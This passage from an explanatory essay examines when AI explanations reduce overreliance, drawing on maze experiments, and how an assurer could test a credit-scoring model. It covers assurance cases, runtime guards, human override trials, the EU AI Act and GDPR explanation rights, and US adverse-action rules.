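Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task in which explanations clearly helped. In five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested exits. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggested exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

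On easy and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the hardest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, it reduced overreliance and made participants more accurate. A route written out in words, such as "left, up, right", was no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace it themselves.

One version also coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, to make the mistakes more obvious. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw it. In another experiment, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

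Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by arguing that people check an AI's answer when the benefit seems worth the effort. Suppose a loan officer expects f to be wrong about one applicant in 20, and catching a mistake is worth £100 to her. If checking always reveals a mistake when there is one, each check is worth £5 on average. She will probably check if it takes a minute, but not if it takes an hour of reading bank statements.

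This would explain many of the disappointing results elsewhere. Reading a review with highlights takes about as long as reading it without them, so the highlights save little effort. Clinicians may also spend little time on explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age from scans, and adding explanations did not significantly change the average time per image (17.2 seconds in one stage and 19.6 seconds in the next).

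Unlike most AI explanations, a route through a maze lets people check the answer without knowing anything about the AI. The researchers only simulated the AI, so the route could not reveal any real reasoning. Participants benefited from being able to verify an output, not from understanding a system. By contrast, a map of the parts of an X-ray that influenced a model's output gives doctors some information about the model but does not settle whether the patient has pneumonia.

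Explanations are therefore most likely to help users accept correct answers and reject wrong ones if the task is hard, the explanation makes the answer much easier to check, and the user has a reason to check it. The user must also be able to recognise a mistake, though this does not always require expertise. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that when the AI and a lay reader of a radiology report had both been wrong, the reader switched to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The explanation may have drawn attention to a part of the report that the reader had missed.

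Changing how people work with the system can help too. The apartment experiments suggest that it may help to warn users about unusual cases and perhaps to ask for their own estimate first. Other researchers have used "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in one such study, people followed fewer wrong predictions but also fewer correct ones. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a lender that chose its software based on which version its staff preferred might choose badly.

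### Replacing explanation with verification

These experiments give Afroogh and colleagues good grounds to doubt that explanations alone lead users to trust AI appropriately. They propose interactive AI instead, in which users would rely on outputs that experts have certified, much as patients rely on their doctors. For AI agents that choose their own tools and actions, they also want audit trails that are hard to tamper with and software that enforces rules while the agents run. They would have users question recommendations, for example by asking why one might be wrong.

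Certification works well for deciding whether an organisation should use a system at all, but it helps less with individual decisions. A certificate that f is right about 97% of applicants gives a loan officer no way to identify the other 3%. It could also encourage overreliance if she takes it as a reason to stop checking, though this is a guess, because none of the experiments described here compared users of a certified system with users of an explained one. Experts could check every decision instead, but at 15 minutes each, 10,000 applications would take 2,500 hours.

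The maze experiments suggest a way to reduce that work. The drawn route was an explanation, and it was useful because it made the answer easy to verify. Afroogh and colleagues' objection to unfaithful models of models does not apply to explanations of this kind, because the user checks the answer directly. If f's output comes with a note that the applicant's file shows a default in March, the loan officer can ask the bank whether the default happened without needing to know how f weighed it.

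## What an assurer must show for each claim

A loan officer can check one default by calling the bank, but an assurer has to judge thousands of decisions and can check only some of them. The assurer therefore needs claims specific enough for a test to refute. The table turns each label into such a claim about the lending system.

| Label | What the assurer examines | For whom | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
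|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | The model that makes the decisions | The lender's analysts | Analysts score 20 applicants by hand and predict the effect of changing one fact | They often get the scores or effects wrong |
| Explainable | The reasons in the letters, and the model they describe | Declined applicants | The assurer makes the change named in a letter and runs the model again, then asks applicants what the letter means | The model still declines, or applicants misread the letter |
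| Trustworthy | The whole system, including records, staff and complaints | The people who decide whether to use it, and the people it affects | The assurer compares each promise about the system with documents and outcomes | The lender breaks a promise that matters |

The assurer needs different access for each test. Scoring applicants by hand requires the formula, checking a letter requires only permission to run the model, and finding false defaults requires original documents from outside the lender.

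### Measuring interpretability and explainability

Levene and colleagues see no clear consensus on how to measure either property. They describe three levels of evaluation taken from earlier research.

In an application-level evaluation, the intended users test explanations in their real work. A radiologist might test software that marks fractures on X-rays, comparing its explanations with a human's explanations of the same decisions. A human-level evaluation is cheaper because it uses simpler tasks and people without expertise, who might look at several explanations and choose the best. A functional-level evaluation replaces people with a substitute measure such as the depth of a decision tree, where a shallower tree scores better as long as it remains accurate enough.

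Depth is easy to calculate, but a tree with short paths can still have thousands of leaves, so an assurer who uses depth should also count the leaves. Levene and colleagues add that functional-level evaluation works best when someone has already tested the same type of model on people.

People asked to choose the best explanation may prefer a simple false one. Loan officers may also work well with an explanation that misdescribes the model. None of the three levels directly checks whether an explanation matches the model, so the assurer has to test that separately.

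### An assurance case for the lender

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Suppose the lender wants to use f, send letters to declined applicants, and let loan officers overrule the model. The top claim could be that the system will stay within four stated limits for the next 12 months, with one subclaim for each limit.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Can an explanation support it? |
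|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: at most 5% of approved applicants default within a year | Repayment records | No, though it can raise doubts |
| Fairness: fewer than 2% of applicants in any group have a false default on record | Comparison of records with original documents | No, though it can suggest where to look |
| Faithful reasons: at least 99% of letters name a change that would have led to approval | Repeat runs of f with that change | Yes, because the subclaim is about the explanation |
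| Human override: officers correct at least 70% of wrong recommendations and overturn at most 5% of right ones | A trial with known mistakes | Only if the trial shows that it helps officers |

Suppose an assurer checks the accuracy claim and finds that 42 of 1,200 approved applicants defaulted, or 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.6% to 4.7%, which is within the limit. With seven defaults among only 200 applicants, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be about 1.7% to 7.0%, too wide to show that the rate is within the limit. Levene and colleagues consider any measurement incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty.

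Repayment records cover only people who received loans. To learn about the others, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants whom f would decline, and accept some losses. The test cases should also resemble the applicants the system will assess. Levene and colleagues mention another check, combinatorial coverage, which measures how many combinations of values for a few inputs the tests include. Thirty yes-or-no facts form 435 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, so complete coverage of pairs means 1,740 combinations. Each test case covers 435 of them, so covering every pair is far more practical than testing every possible applicant.

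A faithful explanation cannot show that f is accurate, but it can weaken the case for that claim. For example, if the explanation showed that f relies heavily on which branch received the application, the assurer would have to ask whether f would still be accurate if the branches were reorganised.

To check a fairness claim, the assurer could choose 150 applicants at random from each group and compare their records with original documents. If none of the records in a group shows a false default, the assurer can be about 95% confident that the group's rate of false defaults is below 2%. If one does, the assurer would need to check about 240 people in that group in total, and find no other false defaults, to reach the same confidence. In the minority group from the earlier example, where the rate was 12%, a sample of 150 would contain about 18 false defaults, which explanations of f would not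 have revealed.

The letters are easier to test. The assurer picks 300 at random, makes the change each one describes to the original application, and enters the new application into the version of f that made the decision. If f approves all 300, the assurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters are wrong. The lender has to keep old versions of f for this test, since a retrained model might give a different answer. The assurer can separately test whether applicants understand the letters by asking some of them what they would need to change.

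The number of recommendations that officers overrule shows little about whether human override works. Suppose f makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An officer who overrules exactly those 50 and one who overrules 50 at random both have an override rate of 5%, but the first corrects every mistake, while the second corrects two or three and creates about 47 new ones. A better test is to mix known mistakes into a set of past applications whose outcomes the lender knows, and count how many the officers catch. The mistakes should be as hard to spot as real ones. Running the trial with and without explanations would show whether the explanations help, which the experiments on users suggest can't be assumed.

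The case also needs expiry conditions, because a recession, a new credit bureau or a retrained model could make the evidence out of date before the 12 months are over. None of the subclaims concerns privacy or security, so the lender could not use this case to claim that the whole system is trustworthy.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The lender's system would therefore normally count as high-risk.

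Providers must make such systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups. An assurer could use much of this information in the case above.

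The article requires people to be able to interpret the *output*, which is closer to NIST's use of "interpret" than to Rudin's. An opaque model could meet the requirement if the lender's staff knew what a score of 0.40 meant and when not to rely on it. Instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks this ability could argue that there is nothing to describe.

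The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too readily. Oversight is partly a defence against risks that remain after the other requirements are met. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. A working override button would be evidence that officers can overrule f, but an assurer would need a trial like the one above to show that they overrule the right decisions.

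Neither article applies to credit scoring yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a high-risk system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Only one such standard for high-risk AI had been published by then, on quality management, so assurers still have no harmonised standard for testing whether a deployer can interpret a system's output.

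Under the amended Act, the rules cover a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a private lender introduced f in November 2027, it might not have to follow Articles 13 and 14 until it significantly changed the system's design. The lender would need to settle with its lawyers whether monthly retraining could count as such a change.

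### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

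This right has a different start date, 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment kept this as the Act's general start date. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an unofficial guide, gives the same date. So the right already formally applies in December 2026.

A declined applicant might have trouble relying on Article 86 today. The article covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exception for systems already in use could also limit the right it grants.

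The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, offers a firmer basis because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions outside the GDPR's scope. If f declines an applicant automatically, the GDPR is the first law to check. Article 86 may apply if f advises an officer who uses real judgment to make the decision.

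In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the GDPR requires. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, a woman wanted a phone contract, but an algorithm judged her financially unreliable. She asked for an explanation, and the company refused, partly to protect its trade secrets.

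In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind her actual result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

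Even the simple formula for g would show an applicant that a recent default subtracts 0.45, but not that the lender has a default on record for them. Someone the bureau has confused with another person of the same name needs to know that to challenge the decision. A useful letter would name the default, say where the record came from, and say whether the applicant would have been approved without it.

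BEUC argues that explanations should also help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. This would strengthen the right to an explanation, but bias is hard to detect from an individual letter because it covers only one applicant's record.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have a narrower and much older duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, but the lender does not have to explain how each one counted against the applicant.

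The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that lenders that use complex algorithms have the same duty. The duty comes from the Act, so it would still apply if the Bureau withdrew its guidance.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes one acceptable way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the threshold, and reports the largest shortfalls. Under g, the people just above the threshold have no recent default and no stable income. A declined applicant always falls 0.45 short of them on default history and never falls short on income, so the lender reports the recent default, which is also the fact that would have changed the decision.

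The method is harder to apply to f, because the value of a stable income depends on the default record. The lender could use Shapley values to divide the shortfall. Compared with an applicant who has a stable income and no default, one with a default and no stable income loses 0.45 for the default and 0.35 for income. A letter that gave only the default as the main reason would name a factor that f used. But without the default, the applicant would still score only 0.40 and be declined. A reason can therefore be specific and true without telling the applicant how to get a loan, and the letter would fail the third subclaim in the assurance case.

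### Assurance without understanding the model

The lender's limits are loose enough to test with a few hundred cases. Systems that can kill people need much stricter limits, which soon become impractical to test. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) defines an assured system as one that we have good reasons to believe will cause certain harms very rarely or never. "Very rarely" might mean once in a million uses. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, an assurer would need about three million trials without a failure. At 10,000 applications a year, that would take the lender 300 years. For some critical systems, the standard is less than one failure in a billion.

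Bloomfield and Rushby's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing alone cannot justify confidence in such low failure rates.
2. Engineers therefore also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.
3. Nobody can understand machine-learned components this well, because developers build their behaviour by experiment and the internal workings are opaque.
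4. Therefore, assurance should rely as little as possible on those components and as much as possible on the system around them.

Engineers can surround the AI with "guards", simpler systems that check its behaviour while it runs. They can build some guards by conventional methods and understand them thoroughly, so the overall system can be safe even if the AI is not very reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this approach to older methods for using commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

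The lender could use a short program to guard against false defaults. Before the lender refuses anyone with a default on record, the program would rerun f with the record changed to "no recent default". For an applicant with a stable income, the score would rise from 0.30 to 0.90. The default decided that case, so a member of staff would check that it was real. For an applicant without a stable income, the score would rise only from 0.10 to 0.40, and the lender would refuse the application with or without the default. Even then, the refusal letter should not mention the default unless someone has checked it.

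An engineer could verify this guard completely without knowing how f works, but a guard can only catch a mistake that someone has defined in advance. No program can determine, at the time of the decision, that a declined applicant would have repaid. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards depend on well-defined requirements and that some guards need AI themselves, since a guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles. They therefore describe a range of designs, which differ in how much of the safety case depends on the AI.

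The third step of their argument is too broad if it covers every model that learns from data, because a training procedure could produce g, which anyone can follow completely. But the second step requires more than understanding the formula. An engineer who knew g by heart could still be unaware that the credit bureau confuses people with the same surname. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that failures often happen because designers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who carried out a wider analysis of two systems, one for monitoring prescription drugs and one for face recognition in criminal justice, and found social and technical hazards in both that nobody had recognised.

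An interpretable model may therefore need fewer guards, but the lender would still need a guard against false defaults.

Bloomfield and Rushby use "trustworthiness" for the opposite approach of trying to assure the AI component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They avoid calling their own systems trustworthy, partly because the word sounds somewhat human, a worry they share with Ryan. They criticize the trustworthiness approach for often lacking a realistic assessment of how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. They still think both approaches have merit and many systems need a mixture.

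### Who gathers the evidence

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance more broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, using methods that range from risk assessments and bias audits to formal verification. This suits many kinds of organisation. A lender, for example, can start with a bias audit and add stronger evidence later. But a risk assessment alone would not satisfy Bloomfield and Rushby, who require a justified limit on how often failures occur.

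Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a more detailed procedure. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, separate assurance from auditing. In their usage, an audit usually examines a system's results after deployment and looks for failures. Assurance also examines how people built the system, can begin during development, and aims to help them improve it. Their framework has four parts:

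- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the communities affected
- a "maturity matrix" that rates the process and its results against good practice
- a template for the final report, with recommendations

For the lender, the interviews might be the most valuable part. People with common surnames may already know that the bureau confuses them with others, while the developers of f may never have heard of the problem. After learning of it from the interviews, the assurer could measure the error rate and an engineer could build a guard, which they might not otherwise think to do.

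The maturity matrix draws on data, models and test results as well as procedures. The assurer still has to decide what result is acceptable for each use.

The researchers tried the framework on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. They also interviewed experts in assurance, auditing and governance. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. Most tools for responsible AI receive less testing. Earlier work the researchers cite found that about two-thirds of them lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

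The two pilots do not yet show that the framework improves systems. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using an approach and getting the desired results, and the pilots cannot establish that link because they had no comparison group. The research team also ran the pilots itself, so other assurers might find the framework harder to use or reach different ratings. The team calls for larger and longer studies.

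Independence is another difficulty. Kim and colleagues prefer third-party assurance because it reduces conflicts of interest, but their definition of a third party excludes only the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, it would allow the lender's own compliance department to assess f. That department may know the business and have easy access to records, but it works for managers who want f approved. A lender that relies on its assessment should at least let an outsider choose the sample of records and letters to check.
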